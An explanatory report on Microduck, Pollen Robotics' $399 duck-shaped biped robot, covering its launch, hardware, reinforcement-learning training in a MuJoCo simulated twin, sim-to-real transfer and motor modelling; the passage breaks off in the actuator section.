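# Microduck: how a small two-legged robot learns skills in simulation

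## What Microduck is and how a robot can learn in simulation

Microduck is a two-legged robot, 25 cm tall and shaped roughly like a duck. Neural networks control its movements. Its makers trained them on a simulated copy of the robot and then installed them on the real one. On 27 August 2026, Pollen Robotics, the robotics team of the AI company Hugging Face, presented Microduck and opened pre-orders at $399 before taxes and shipping. According to the launch post, *Meet Microduck*, the robot can walk, sit, crouch, pick things up with its beak, roller-skate and get back up from many common falls.

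Buyers can drive Microduck with the included game controller, without writing any code. But Hugging Face mainly intends it for AI developers who will teach it new tricks, as Fried (2026) reported on launch day in *Hugging Face debuts Microduck, an adorable $399 waddling robot*. Pollen Robotics also hopes to see it in classrooms. The training software is open source and has been public since the launch. Pollen does not release the mechanical and electronic designs, and in its *Press kit* it asks journalists not to call the robot open-source hardware.

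### The makers and their earlier robot

Former researchers from Inria, France's national research institute for computing, founded Pollen in Bordeaux in 2016. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish and download AI models, bought the firm in April 2025 for an undisclosed amount (Kahn, 2025, *AI company Hugging Face buys humanoid robot company Pollen Robotics*). Pollen was then building a humanoid robot called Reachy 2. As of 4 December 2026, the chip maker Nvidia still aimed to complete a $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

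Microduck is Pollen's second consumer robot. The first, Reachy Mini, is a desktop robot that came out in 2025. It can turn its body, move its head and two antennas, listen, and talk. Developers mostly use it to give a chatbot a face. Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini* lists a wired version at $399 and one with a battery and Wi-Fi at $499. Pollen has shipped more than 10,000 Reachy Minis.

The makers call Reachy Mini a platform for AI that interacts and Microduck a platform for AI that acts. The two overlap somewhat, since Microduck has a microphone and a speaker and makes odd little noises, though no words. But unlike Reachy Mini, which sits on a desk, Microduck can fall over. Its software has to adjust its balance many times a second just to keep it standing, and most of Microduck's engineering goes into this problem.

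### Orders and deliveries

The robot sold quickly. Colinmaire (2026), in *Microduck*, relayed figures from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, showing over $1 million of pre-orders about six hours after the announcement and over $2.6 million after 24 hours. That is roughly 6,500 robots at $399 each, or about 4,400 if every buyer also took all three optional packs of accessories and spare parts for another $197. A Pollen spokesperson told Popular Science that Reachy Mini sold 3,000 in its first week, and hoped that Microduck would beat that figure. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fried that 50,000 sales would be a great success.

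At launch, Pollen aimed to make the first deliveries before Christmas 2026 in North America, Europe and the UK. (The shop listing, Pollen Robotics' *Microduck*, gives a price of €340 and adds Japan and South Korea to the countries served.) By 3 September, Colinmaire reported, Pollen's order site no longer guaranteed Christmas delivery for new orders. The company now estimated delivery in four to six months and would ship orders first come, first served. Someone who ordered that day could therefore expect a robot between early January and early March 2027. The Christmas target set on 27 August still stood for the earliest customers. No later estimate appears to have replaced these two by early December 2026.

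### Learning from a score

An engineer could try to write rules for how Microduck should walk, such as which foot to lift, which way to lean and what to do if the body tips. In reinforcement learning, the engineer instead defines a score for how well the robot is doing, and a training program searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores highly. The rest of this report relies on a few terms from reinforcement learning.

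The *policy* is the neural network that controls the robot. A neural network can be thought of as a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Fifty times a second, the policy receives an *observation* and returns an *action*. On Microduck, the observation is a list of 61 numbers that includes sensor readings, the policy's last action and the current command, such as to walk forwards at a given speed. The action is a list of 14 numbers, each a target angle for one joint, and the motors move the joints towards those angles.

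The *reward* is a number that the training program computes at every step to measure how well the robot is doing. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting position until the robot falls or time runs out. Duck Together, a group outside Pollen, trained its own walking policy and reports in *MicroDuck RL* that episodes averaged about 920 steps, or a little over 18 seconds of walking.

Training does not try to make the reward large at each separate moment, because the consequences of a bad action usually arrive later. A foot in the wrong place costs nothing until the duck hits the floor. So the training program looks at the *return*, the sum of all the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards counting for a little less:

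$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward that comes one second (50 steps) later counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

Suppose the simulated duck tips forward by a few degrees while walking. The tilt appears in the observation. During training the program adds some randomness to every action, so two copies of the duck in exactly the same position will do slightly different things. Copy A leaves its leg where it was and falls within half a second, which ends the episode. In copy B the randomness puts the foot further forward, so the duck catches itself and walks on for ten seconds. Say that each time step spent upright earns 1 point. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, copy A collects a return of about 22 from the moment it tipped, and copy B about 99. The training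 program then changes the weights very slightly, so that the policy is a bit more likely to move the foot forward after a similar observation and a bit less likely to leave the leg where it was.

Each such adjustment barely changes the policy, but training consists of an enormous number of them. By the end, the policy responds to a forward tilt by putting a foot out, although nobody wrote a rule about tilting.

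The points in this example are invented, and one point for staying upright would be a poor reward for walking because a robot could earn it by standing still. Pollen calls its walk a "velocity-tracking gait", which means that the reward also depends on how closely the robot's speed matches the commanded speed. Reinforcement learning produces whatever behavior scores well, which may not be what the engineer intended, so writing the reward is a large part of the work.

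### Why the practice happens in a simulator

A robot learning this way falls over many times. A *simulator* is a program that calculates, in very short time steps, how the parts of a body move under gravity, the pull of the motors and contact with the ground. Pollen trains on a physics model of Microduck that it calls the simulated twin. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which describes a set of robot-training tools built on the same physics engine, lists safety and cheap data as the two obvious benefits of simulation. A simulated duck cannot break, and the program can put it back on its feet instantly after a fall.

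The larger benefit of simulation is that it produces experience quickly. Microduck's training code uses mjlab, a framework designed to run thousands of simulated robots at once on a single graphics processor (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, *mjlab*, 2026). Each copy is called a *parallel environment*. Duck Together used 4,096 of them, so each simulated second produced 4,096 seconds of experience, or about 68 minutes. A real Microduck runs for around an hour on one battery, so it would need more than a full charge to collect the same amount.

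*Sim-to-real transfer* means training a policy in a simulator and then running it on a real robot. This can work because the policy only receives 61 numbers and returns 14, and the 61 can come from either a physics program or the real robot's sensors. But the two sources never agree exactly, and engineers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap. If the simulated motors are a little stronger than the real ones, or the simulated floor has a little more grip, the policy will learn a way of walking that relies on the extra strength or grip, and the real duck will stumble.

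### The whole loop

Dealing with the gap usually takes more than one attempt. Pollen Robotics' product page, *Microduck*, lists four steps: train in simulation, deploy on the robot, refine the simulation, and publish the result for others to use. Here is the working part of the loop in more detail.

1. The developer writes a reward for the behaviour and trains a policy in the simulator, on their own computer or on one rented from Hugging Face.
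2. They export the finished policy to a file in the ONNX format, a standard way of storing neural networks. The file holds what is needed to turn observations into actions, and leaves out the machinery of training.
3. They install the file on the robot, which runs the policy 50 times a second on its own small processor.
4. They compare what the robot does with what the simulated duck did. Perhaps it drifts to the left, or its feet drag.
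5. They look for the cause and correct the simulation: a motor that was too strong, say, or a weight in the wrong place. Sometimes the fault lies in the reward instead.
6. They train again with the corrected version, and go back to step 2.

The developer diagnoses problems in steps 4 and 5. Other projects make more of the corrections before they use the real robot. *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes a procedure that trains a policy in increasingly realistic stages. At each stage, the policy either advances or goes back for further improvement. The procedure was tried on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Microduck's loop is simpler and relies more on tests with the real robot. This is practical because Microduck weighs less than 800 grams and falls onto carpet when a test fails.

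### The robot does not learn from its falls

In the workflow that Pollen has published, learning means changing the weights of a policy, and this happens on another computer. Microduck runs the resulting policy unchanged, so even after a hundred falls it has the same weights and, in the same situation, the same tendency to fall. It does get up again, which looks a lot like learning, but Pollen trained that movement in advance. Popular Science wrote that the whole idea behind Microduck is that it "constantly learns from its mistakes and gets better over time", which is wrong as a description of the physical robot.

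Gear Live (2026) correctly reported at launch that training happens on the owner's machine, and that the robot's processor, a budget chip with 1 GB of memory, is there to run the finished policy. The software is better evidence of this than the small processor, since a robot with such a chip could in principle still do a little slow learning on board or send its experience elsewhere. Seeed Studio, an electronics company that has written a guide to training Microduck policies, warns that Pollen's official ONNX files, which the robot runs, contain no training state and that nobody can turn them back into a checkpoint, a saved point from which training could resume.

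Improvements to the robot come as new files. A developer writes in notes accompanying a copy of the robot's software on Hugging Face that the control program cannot move the robot without its policy files, and that a single update command "turns a standing robot into a walking one".

Popular Science does go on to explain, correctly, that users train the robot through its simulated twin and then transfer the skills to the real machine. The trial and error happens in the simulator, and a fall on the living-room floor is a test of a policy already trained there. The makers' own language makes it easy to think the robot learns from the fall itself. Delangue described the robot to Fried as "made to move, ready to fall", and Pollen's launch post says the body is small because a robot has to try things, fail and try again. A fall can still lead to a better robot if the owner works out why it happened,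 corrects the simulation or the reward, trains a new policy and installs it.

Duck Together trained its walking policy without using a physical robot. The run took one hour and 59 minutes on a desktop graphics card. The group reports that the policy stands and walks stably in simulation but holds a commanded speed less well than Pollen's official policy.

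## A small body made to survive falls

Microduck has 15 motors, and its policies control 14 of them. Ten of these are in the legs, with five in each leg spread over the hip, knee and ankle. The other four are in the neck and head, and they let the duck look around and help it lower its beak to the floor. The fifteenth motor almost certainly opens and closes the beak.

Pollen Robotics says in its press kit only that the 15 motors are spread across the "legs, head and neck", but a policy seems to control 14 of them, and the fifteenth probably moves the beak. According to the developer notes in Hugging Face's *Policies*, 42 of the 61 numbers in an observation describe the joints, with three for each of 14 joints, and another four are commands for the head. The robot's control program also rejects any policy file that does not return exactly 14 numbers. The beak is the only other part that Pollen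 describes as moving. So when Microduck picks up a sock, a policy lowers the body until the beak reaches the floor, and other software has to close the beak at the right moment.

Santiago Pavon of Pollen put the most Microduck can pick up at roughly 100 grams, about the weight of a bar of soap, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is selling a $399 robot duck with open-source software*.

### Sensors, computer and battery

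Pollen marked some of the specifications as provisional at launch.

| Part | Specification | Still provisional |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors | Two, one in the body and one in the head | |
| Depth sensor | 8 × 8 grid of distance readings | Range |
| Camera | One, facing forwards, with a light that shows when it is in use | Resolution and field of view |
| Sound | Microphones and a speaker | |
| NFC (the short-range radio in contactless cards) | Two antennas, one in the head and one in the beak | |
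| Wireless | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Versions |
| Computer | Rockchip RK3566 with 1 GB of memory and 32 GB of storage | |
| Battery | Removable, 2,600 mAh, around one hour of use | |

Pollen had also not settled the recommended age or the programming languages that its developer kit would support.

The motion sensors are inertial measurement units, which measure rotation and acceleration. Software can use these readings to work out which way is down. The depth sensor, which Pollen calls a LiDAR, times how long light takes to bounce back from 64 directions. Its output is more like a 64-pixel photograph than a scan from the spinning LiDARs on top of driverless cars, to which Popular Science compared it.

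The policies use very little of this equipment. The 50 Hz control loop doesn't take in data from the camera or the depth sensor, although a reader of The Next Web could easily conclude that it does. An observation consists of the joint numbers, the command, three numbers for how fast the robot is rotating and three for the direction of gravity. Microduck can follow a laser dot only because other software processes the camera images and turns them into commands such as "go left". If that software fails to detect a chair leg, the policy will walk the duck straight into it.

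The control loop doesn't need a powerful computer either. The nine official policy files total about 6 MB. At the usual four bytes per weight, an average policy has roughly 170,000 weights, so running it 50 times a second takes under ten million multiplications per second. The RK3566, a cheap four-core chip, can do billions. This is why Microduck can walk without an internet connection, as Circuit Digest's *This MicroDuck Robot Based on an RK3566 Has No Arms* points out.

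The battery is an NP-F550, a common format for video cameras, so owners can buy replacements from many companies. It holds about 19 watt-hours at its nominal 7.2 volts. If it lasts an hour, the motors and electronics use about 19 watts on average.

### What a fall costs

When a robot topples over, gravity gives it an energy of

$$E = mgh$$

where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is 9.8 m/s² and $h$ is the height through which its centre of mass drops. Microduck weighs a little under 0.8 kg. Its centre of mass is probably about halfway up, so it drops by at most about 0.12 m. That gives 0.8 × 9.8 × 0.12, or about 1 joule. A bar of soap that falls from a height of one metre hits the floor with the same energy.

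Pollen's humanoid, Reachy 2, is much larger. *Reachy 2* lists a mass of 50 kg and an adjustable height of 136 to 166 cm. The robot has a wheeled base instead of legs, so it is less likely to fall, but it still serves as an example of a robot this size. If its centre of mass dropped by 0.75 m, the energy would be about 370 joules, similar to that of a 20 kg suitcase falling off a high shelf and nearly 400 times as much as for Microduck.

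Energy rises this steeply because size counts more than once. Suppose an engineer doubles every dimension of a robot and keeps the same materials. The new robot has eight times the volume, so it has eight times the mass, and its centre of mass has twice as far to fall. The energy is 16 times as large. In general, for bodies of the same shape and with length $L$,

$$E \propto L^3 \times L = L^4$$

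A Microduck scaled up six times, to a height of 1.5 m, would weigh about 170 kg and hit the floor with about 1,200 joules if it fell. Reachy 2 is much lighter than that for its height, so the difference in impact energy between the two robots is smaller than fourth-power scaling would give.

The fourth power is the right comparison for whatever the robot lands on, such as a foot or a cat. It exaggerates the danger to the robot itself, because a bigger robot also has more material to absorb the impact. The energy per kilogram is $gh$, which grows in proportion to height. By this measure, a fall is about six times as hard on Reachy 2 as on Microduck (7.4 joules per kilogram against 1.2), which is still a big difference but much smaller than the factor of 400.

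In its launch post, Pollen Robotics notes that a failed attempt with a large humanoid can be expensive, difficult to reset or too dangerous to try outside a lab. Microduck can usually get back up by itself, so its owner doesn't have to keep walking over to it. Axios' *Hugging Face debuts "Microduck," a $399 robot* (2026) gives another reason to expect falls: Delangue wants the robots to teach people that robots make mistakes.

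All of this makes it plausible that Microduck will survive many falls, but it isn't a test result. Neither the press kit nor the launch post specifies how many falls the robot can take, or from what height. The height matters because Pollen advertises a robot that fits on a desk. If Microduck walks off a desk 75 cm high, it hits the floor with about 7 joules, seven times the energy of toppling over on the spot.

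### What smallness costs

Microduck's falls do little damage, but it has less time to prevent them than a taller robot would. A short robot falls over faster for the same reason that a pencil is harder to balance on a fingertip than a broom. A simple model treats the robot as a stick that pivots at the feet, with all its weight at the centre of mass. In this model, a small uncorrected tilt grows about 2.7-fold every $\sqrt{h/g}$ seconds, where $h$ is now the height of the centre of mass. This time is 0.11 seconds for Microduck and 0.28 seconds for a robot the size of Reachy 2. At 50 decisions per second, Microduck's policy can act five or six times in that interval, while the same control loop on the larger robot could act about 14 times.

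Its motors are another weak point. Each is a *servo*, a small motor with gears, a position sensor and its own controller. Small, cheap servos deliver little torque (turning force), and friction and a drop in battery voltage can noticeably reduce it. Their gears also have proportionally more *backlash*, or free play between the teeth, because manufacturers can't shrink the gaps as easily as the gears. A gap of the same size lets a small gear turn through a larger angle than a big one.

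The robot's computing power is also limited. The RK3566 handles walking easily, but The Next Web reports that Pollen hopes owners will add voice recognition, navigation and mapping. These can need far more memory and processing than a walking policy. Because the robot has only 1 GB of memory, developers will have to use small models or send the data over Wi-Fi to a bigger computer.

### Earlier ducks

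Open Duck Mini, a home-built robot by the developer Antoine Pirrone, came before Microduck. Ecosyste.ms' *Open_Duck_Mini*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, shows that he created its repository in May 2024, under the username apirrone, with the description "Making a mini version of the BDX droid". The BDX droids are two-legged character robots that Disney developed for its theme parks. According to TechRadar, there are no plans to sell them to consumers, so anyone who wanted one at home had to build something similar. Dozens of people have since built their own Open Duck Mini.

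Pollen's launch post mentions neither robot. It says that the duck character "grew naturally from the robot's proportions, beak, and waddling gait". That may be true, but Microduck is also clearly connected to Pirrone. According to the notes on Hugging Face, the official policies came from the repository apirrone/microduck_runtime. More recently, apirrone trained another Microduck policy with Pollen's own code and published it in *basketball_walk*. Pollen's list of the core team, which gives no surnames, begins with an "Antoine".

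Microduck also seems to use some of Disney's ideas about control. In their paper, Disney's engineers divide their robot's movements into three classes: perpetual ones such as standing, periodic ones such as walking, and episodic ones that play once and end. An operator uses a joystick to control the robot's walking speed, head and torso, and the policies determine how the legs move. Microduck similarly has separate policies for walking and standing, and others for single actions such as a kick or a forward roll. Its command has 13 numbers: three for velocity, four for the head and six for the pose of the body. Disney's head command also has four numbers, one for height and three for orientation.

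Pirrone even calls his basketball walk a "perpetual" policy, meaning it runs until someone stops it. Disney's engineers would have called it periodic, so he has not copied their scheme exactly. These similarities make it likely that Microduck's developers borrowed from Disney's approach, though they could have reached some of them independently. It is harder to tell whether any parts or code came from Open Duck Mini, since Pollen's launch material does not discuss it.

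### What "open source" covers

Open Duck Mini is entirely open source, including its hardware. Only Microduck's software is open source, and Pollen has no plans to open up the hardware, a company representative told The Register. This is easy to miss because Pollen's product page advertises a "25 cm open-source biped" and Delangue announced "a tiny $399 open-source robot".

Microduck has three different levels of openness.

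- **The software** has an Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may read it, change it and sell products based on it, provided they keep the required notices.
- **The 3D model files** that the simulator uses are public, but their licence does not allow commercial use.
- **The mechanical and electronic design files** are not public.

The 3D model files are of limited use for building a duck. Developers can download them, and one Hugging Face user's copy of the simulation includes them as STL meshes, which describe the surface of each part using triangles. A simulator needs little more than that to draw the duck and calculate its collisions. Someone building the duck also needs circuit diagrams, the material of each part and how tightly it must fit its neighbours, which the meshes don't include. For comparison, *AGILOped* (2025) presents a humanoid from the University of Bonn that another laboratory could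 realistically build, because it has an open-source design, a mostly 3D-printed structure and only off-the-shelf components.

An owner can still take the robot apart, measure it themselves and print a new piece. Gear Live therefore slightly overstates the limits on changing the hardware when it concludes that an owner can rewrite "everything the duck thinks and nothing about how it's built".

Pollen's shop sells a $119 Dev Pack for ordinary repairs. It includes three spare motors, five motor cables, two batteries, a dual charger, a screwdriver and spare screws. The batteries and charger cost $39 as a separate pack, which leaves $80 for everything else, or at most about $27 per motor. That is reasonable for fixing one broken joint. Replacing all 15 motors would take five packs and cost $595, considerably more than a new Microduck.

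None of the three packs on sale at launch includes a shell, a leg part or a circuit board. An owner who breaks one of these will have to get a replacement from Pollen or from someone who has redrawn the part. Anyone who wants to sell copies of Microduck can use its software but would have to design the body and electronics themselves.

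## The simulated twin

Microduck's policies train on a model that Pollen exported from the robot's design drawings. The model is a text file for MuJoCo, the simulator's open-source physics engine, which specialises in bodies with many joints.

### What the model file contains

The file describes the duck as a set of rigid bodies connected in a tree. The trunk is the root, each leg is a branch, and the neck and head form another. Every body has a mass, a centre of mass and an inertia, which measures how hard it is to start the body turning about each axis. Design software can calculate all three from a part's shape and density. Every joint has an axis and a range of movement. The simulation also includes a floor.

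The trunk can move freely in three directions and turn freely about three axes. With the 14 joints that the policies control, this gives the duck 20 independent ways of moving.

A simulated body usually has two sets of shapes, as *From Simulation to Reality* (Zakka, 2026), a dissertation by mjlab's lead author, explains. Detailed meshes show what the robot looks like but take no part in collisions. For collisions, the engine uses simple boxes, spheres and capsules, which need much less calculation. These simple shapes also avoid a problem with meshes. MuJoCo can only handle contact between convex shapes, so it silently replaces any other mesh with its convex hull, the shape cling film would take if stretched over the part. An open beak modelled as one mesh would become a solid lump in collisions.

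### One step of physics

Simulated time advances in steps of a few milliseconds. At each step, MuJoCo knows the position and speed of every part and solves an equation for the accelerations:

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^\top f$$

This is Newton's second law for a whole robot. Here $v$ lists the 20 speeds and $\dot v$ lists the accelerations. The matrix $M$ combines the masses and inertias for the robot's current pose, and $c$ covers gravity and the forces that moving limbs exert on each other. The motor torques are $\tau$, and the contact forces are $f$. The matrix $J^\top$ converts a push on the sole of a foot into its effect on the trunk and on every joint in that leg.

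The torques come from a separate model of the servos, which the next section explains. The contact forces are harder to calculate because they and the accelerations depend on each other. MuJoCo first detects which shapes are touching. Then a solver looks for forces that meet three conditions: the floor can push a foot but not pull it, a foot can sink into the floor only very slightly, and friction can't exceed a fixed fraction of the force pressing the foot down. A standing Microduck weighs about 7.8 newtons, so each foot carries about 3.9 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.6, a foot slips when the leg pushes it sideways with more than about 2.3 newtons.

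With the accelerations known, the engine can update the speeds and then the positions. In the simplest scheme, for a time step $h$,

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + h\,\dot v, \qquad q_{\text{new}} = q + h\,v_{\text{new}}$$

where $q$ stands for the positions and joint angles. If both feet are off the floor, $f$ is zero, and in a step of 4 milliseconds the duck picks up about 4 cm/s of downward speed and drops by 0.16 mm.

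The policy runs less often than the physics engine. *nanoG1*, a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid, sets joint targets 50 times per second, and the engine takes five 4-millisecond steps each time. Microduck's policies run at the same rate, and their joint targets also stay fixed while the engine takes several steps.

### Thousands of ducks on one graphics card

Ordinary MuJoCo is good at calculating one step for one robot quickly, while MuJoCo Warp, a version for Nvidia graphics cards, is good at calculating a huge number of steps in total. NVIDIA and Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo Warp (MJWarp)* warns that a single step will probably take longer than in ordinary MuJoCo. This is acceptable for reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of experience but can gather it from many simulated robots.

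A graphics card performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, so MuJoCo Warp keeps the state of all the ducks in one large table, with a row for each duck. It stores the masses and shapes once for all the ducks, unless a developer varies them. As Zakka and colleagues describe, mjlab also records the sequence of operations in a physics step once and replays it, so the main processor doesn't have to issue each instruction again.

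Their paper gives no measured speeds, but Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) measured mjlab's speed in *LocoMuJoCo*. The first two columns below show their results. The other two are calculated from those results, assuming that one step lasts a fiftieth of a second, as it does for Microduck's policies.

| Copies of the robot | Steps per second, all copies | Experience gained per second | Speed of each copy |
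|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 98,000 | 33 minutes | 1.9 × real time |
| 4,096 | 244,000 | 81 minutes | 1.2 × real time |
| 8,192 | 313,000 | 104 minutes | 0.8 × real time |

The last column shows that each simulated robot moves at about the speed of a real one, or slower with 8,192 copies, so nearly all of the advantage comes from running so many. Doubling the number of copies from 4,096 to 8,192 adds only 28% more experience per second. These figures are for mjlab's own tasks and would be somewhat different for Microduck.

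Some published speeds are much higher. *nanoG1* lists 4.0 million steps per second for MuJoCo Warp with a Unitree G1 on a high-end card. But these are physics steps, and the policy acts only once every five, so the speed is 800,000 decisions per second. The figure also leaves out computing observations and rewards and resetting robots that have fallen. For this reason, mjlab's benchmark page, MJLab (2025), reports speeds with and without this work. Published speeds are often measured inconsistently. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their simulators, points out that some include the time spent updating the policy and others don't.

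The physics can run without a graphics card. In *UniLab*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation on a desktop computer's main processor and used the graphics card only to update the policy. Training on one task with PPO, the learning algorithm Microduck also uses, took about 109 minutes, compared with 111 to 121 for mjlab on the same hardware. Ordinary processors are now fast enough for this. *MuJoCoUni* (2026) reports about 1.2 million physics steps per second for a four-legged robot on 16 processor threads. Microduck's owners don't benefit from this yet, because Pollen built its training code on mjlab, which requires an Nvidia card for training, according to its release page.

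Doing so many calculations in parallel can make identical simulations give different results. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven simulators of this kind, including MuJoCo Warp. In one test, a steel ball rolled down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes, in 16 copies with identical starting positions. The cubes could end up in different places from copy to copy and from run to run, by an amount that depended on the simulator. Tiny rounding differences are enough to cause this, because collisions magnify them. So an owner who repeats one of Pollen's training runs with the same settings shouldn't expect to get exactly the same policy.

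### What mjlab adds

MuJoCo Warp only calculates motion, while mjlab handles falls, rewards and commands. For each decision, mjlab converts the policy's output into joint targets, runs the physics steps and checks which ducks have fallen. It then computes the rewards, returns the fallen ducks to a starting position, changes some of the commands, sometimes pushes a few ducks, and assembles the next observations.

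Developers write each of these ingredients as a small, separate function. One function penalizes slipping feet, and another ends an episode when the duck tips over. Developers can then easily build a new task from an old one by swapping a few functions. Zakka and colleagues chose this design after working on MuJoCo Playground, where each task was one long piece of code and the collection became hard to maintain.

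A bad model can make simulated values, such as the position of a leg, grow without limit. mjlab detects this, resets the affected copy and saves its last few states so that a developer can replay the failure.

### Several models of one robot

Pollen uses different versions of the simulated duck for different skills, and they differ mainly in which contacts they include. The walking version leaves out most contacts for the trunk and head.

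This saves a lot of calculation. In MuJoCo Warp, developers have to set a maximum number of contacts in advance, and both memory use and computing time grow with that limit. If they allow 20 contacts per duck, 4,096 ducks need room for 81,920. Setting the limit too low is dangerous because NVIDIA and Google DeepMind don't guarantee any particular behaviour once a simulation exceeds it. The contact solver also refines its answer repeatedly, and it can stop early only when it has finished with every copy. One fallen duck with its head, trunk and both legs on the floor could delay the calculation for all the others.

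Early in training, ducks fall constantly, but each fall ends the episode, so a walking policy has nothing to learn from what happens afterwards. The program can detect a fall from the tilt of the trunk and reset the duck, so it doesn't matter that the head would otherwise pass through the floor.

The models for getting up and for the forward roll keep the contacts between the body and the ground that the walking model omits, because the duck has to start on its back or roll over the ground. These models take more computation to simulate. The skating model adds passive wheels to the feet. The wheels turn freely and have no motors, so the policy can only move the duck by pushing with its legs.

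Each policy was trained only with the contacts in its own model. The walking policy, for instance, has had little or no training with the robot bumping its head on a table leg, but a real Microduck has the same solid shell whichever policy is running.

### What kind of twin it is

Microduck's simulated twin represents the robot's design rather than any single duck. Pollen's product page calls it "the simulated twin the ducks were trained on", so there is one twin for many ducks. In industry, a *digital twin* often means a model of one particular machine, such as a turbine, that receives measurements from the machine and changes as it ages. If a screw works loose in the knee of an owner's Microduck, however, the simulated knee stays as tight as before unless the owner measures the change and edits the model.

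Even a new robot can differ considerably from its design file. Zakka tested this with a low-cost arm called YAM. He used the design model to calculate the torques that should hold the arm still against gravity, but the end of the arm drifted by about 44 cm. After he adjusted the model to fit recordings of that particular arm, the drift fell below half a millimetre.

Microduck's policies should be much less sensitive than this. The arm relied on the calculated torques being right, whereas a policy gets new sensor readings every fiftieth of a second and can correct its movements. But the experiment shows how inaccurate a model can be even when every part has the right shape. The calibration software comes with MuJoCo, so a determined owner could fit the twin to their own duck. Pollen has less reason to fit it to a single robot, because it has to ship the same policy files to thousands of customers.

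### The duck in a browser

Anyone can try the twin in a web browser, without buying a robot. Pollen's product page links to the simulator, which is hosted on Hugging Face's website and isn't meant for training the duck.

Simulating one duck in real time takes much less computation than simulating the thousands that training requires. *nanoG1* has a similar demonstration for its humanoid, in which the browser runs both the physics and the policy while the visitor steers with the arrow keys. The humanoid's policy network has 163,900 weights, about as many as an average Microduck policy.

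The browser version shows what a skill is supposed to look like, but it can't show whether the skill will work on a real floor, because the policy was trained on the same simulated model. A mistake in that model would make the policy look better in the browser than it is on the real robot.

### Learning on a real robot instead

A robot can sometimes learn to walk quickly in the real world, although people often say that robots train in simulation because real-world learning would take far too long. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a 1.2 kg robot with four legs and eight motors and let it learn to walk from its own experience on a real floor. An overhead camera tracked its position, and the reward was how far it moved in the desired direction. The researchers tried two learning algorithms in five 80-minute trials each, and both produced competent walking in about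 an hour. With the simpler algorithm, the robot walked at only 2 to 4 cm/s, but it learned in all five trials.

So a robot can learn to walk in an afternoon, but *nanoG1* needed 75 million decisions, or over 17 days of practice at 50 decisions per second. The gap is due partly to the harder task and partly to the algorithm. The Ant's more advanced algorithm, soft actor-critic, stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, while PPO relies mostly on fresh experience. Relying on fresh experience is wasteful on a real robot, but it hardly matters when a simulator can supply the equivalent of an entire Open Ant trial every second.

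The Ant's success also depended partly on simulation. For the simpler algorithm, the researchers chose the settings by testing 100 combinations on a simulated Ant, ten times each. At 80 minutes per run, the same search on the real robot would have taken 55 days without a break.

An important advantage of practising on the real robot is that there is no simulation error to exploit. Lupu and colleagues also trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tried ten of them on the real Ant. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation came only sixth in reality. Some of their early simulated policies had earned high rewards by jittering the feet very fast, which the real robot couldn't reproduce.

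For a two-legged robot, the main difficulty is falling. The Ant can keep walking when it is upside down, and its task was to go back and forth inside a circle, so nobody had to carry it back to the start. Lupu and colleagues considered a humanoid but decided against it because someone would have to keep resetting it. An untrained Microduck would fall almost at once. If each early attempt lasted half a second and the duck then took five seconds to get up, using a policy it already has, an hour of battery life would include less than six minutes of walking practice.

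Wear is a problem too. The Ant has large motors for its size and runs on wall power, but during the experiments a leg broke (the repair took ten minutes), the feet wore through until the researchers gave them rubbery socks, and the cables sometimes tangled around the legs. The Ant's parts cost about $2,200. A $500 version with plastic gears also learned to walk, but its motors wear out and overheat more easily. Microduck's motors have to fit into a $399 robot, and it would hit the floor hundreds of times an hour.

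Finally, a real duck would need a way to measure its reward. The simulator provides the duck's exact speed, but the walking policy's sensor readings don't include speed over the ground. An owner would probably have to mount a camera on the ceiling, much as the Ant's builders mounted one on a tripod.

Learning on real hardware is still possible. Lupu and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which a simple two-legged robot did it. A more practical option for Microduck might be to train in simulation first and then continue on the robot, since a robot that can already walk would spend much less time on the floor. Pollen's published workflow doesn't include this second stage.

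## How the motors are modelled

At every step, the physics engine needs the torque, or turning force, that each servo applies to its joint. An *actuator model*, a set of equations for the servo, calculates this torque from the policy's target angle. Microduck's makers say that for tiny servos driving an 800 g biped, this model accounts for most of the gap between simulation and reality.

No published measurement seems to divide Microduck's gap into its causes, so "most" is a judgement, though a plausible one. The design files give the length and mass of a leg quite accurately, but not how much torque the gears waste. A small robot also has little torque to spare. Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, note that robots of 20 to 80 kg typically have more than 10 newton-metres (N·m) to spare at each joint. Microduck's servo, the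 Dynamixel XL330, stalls at 0.60 N·m on 6 volts, which means it can't turn against a heavier load. An error of 0.05 N·m in the simulation would hardly matter on the big robots, but it is a twelfth of the XL330's maximum torque.

According to Singh and Makhabel, Microduck's servo simulation uses BAM (Better Actuator Models), an open-source library from researchers in Bordeaux. BAM's documentation describes poor motor models as one major cause among several of the gap between simulation and reality, which is a more modest claim than Microduck's makers make.

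### An ideal servo and a real one

Many simulations treat a servo as a perfect spring with a damper. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, give the usual formula:

$$\tau = k_p(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

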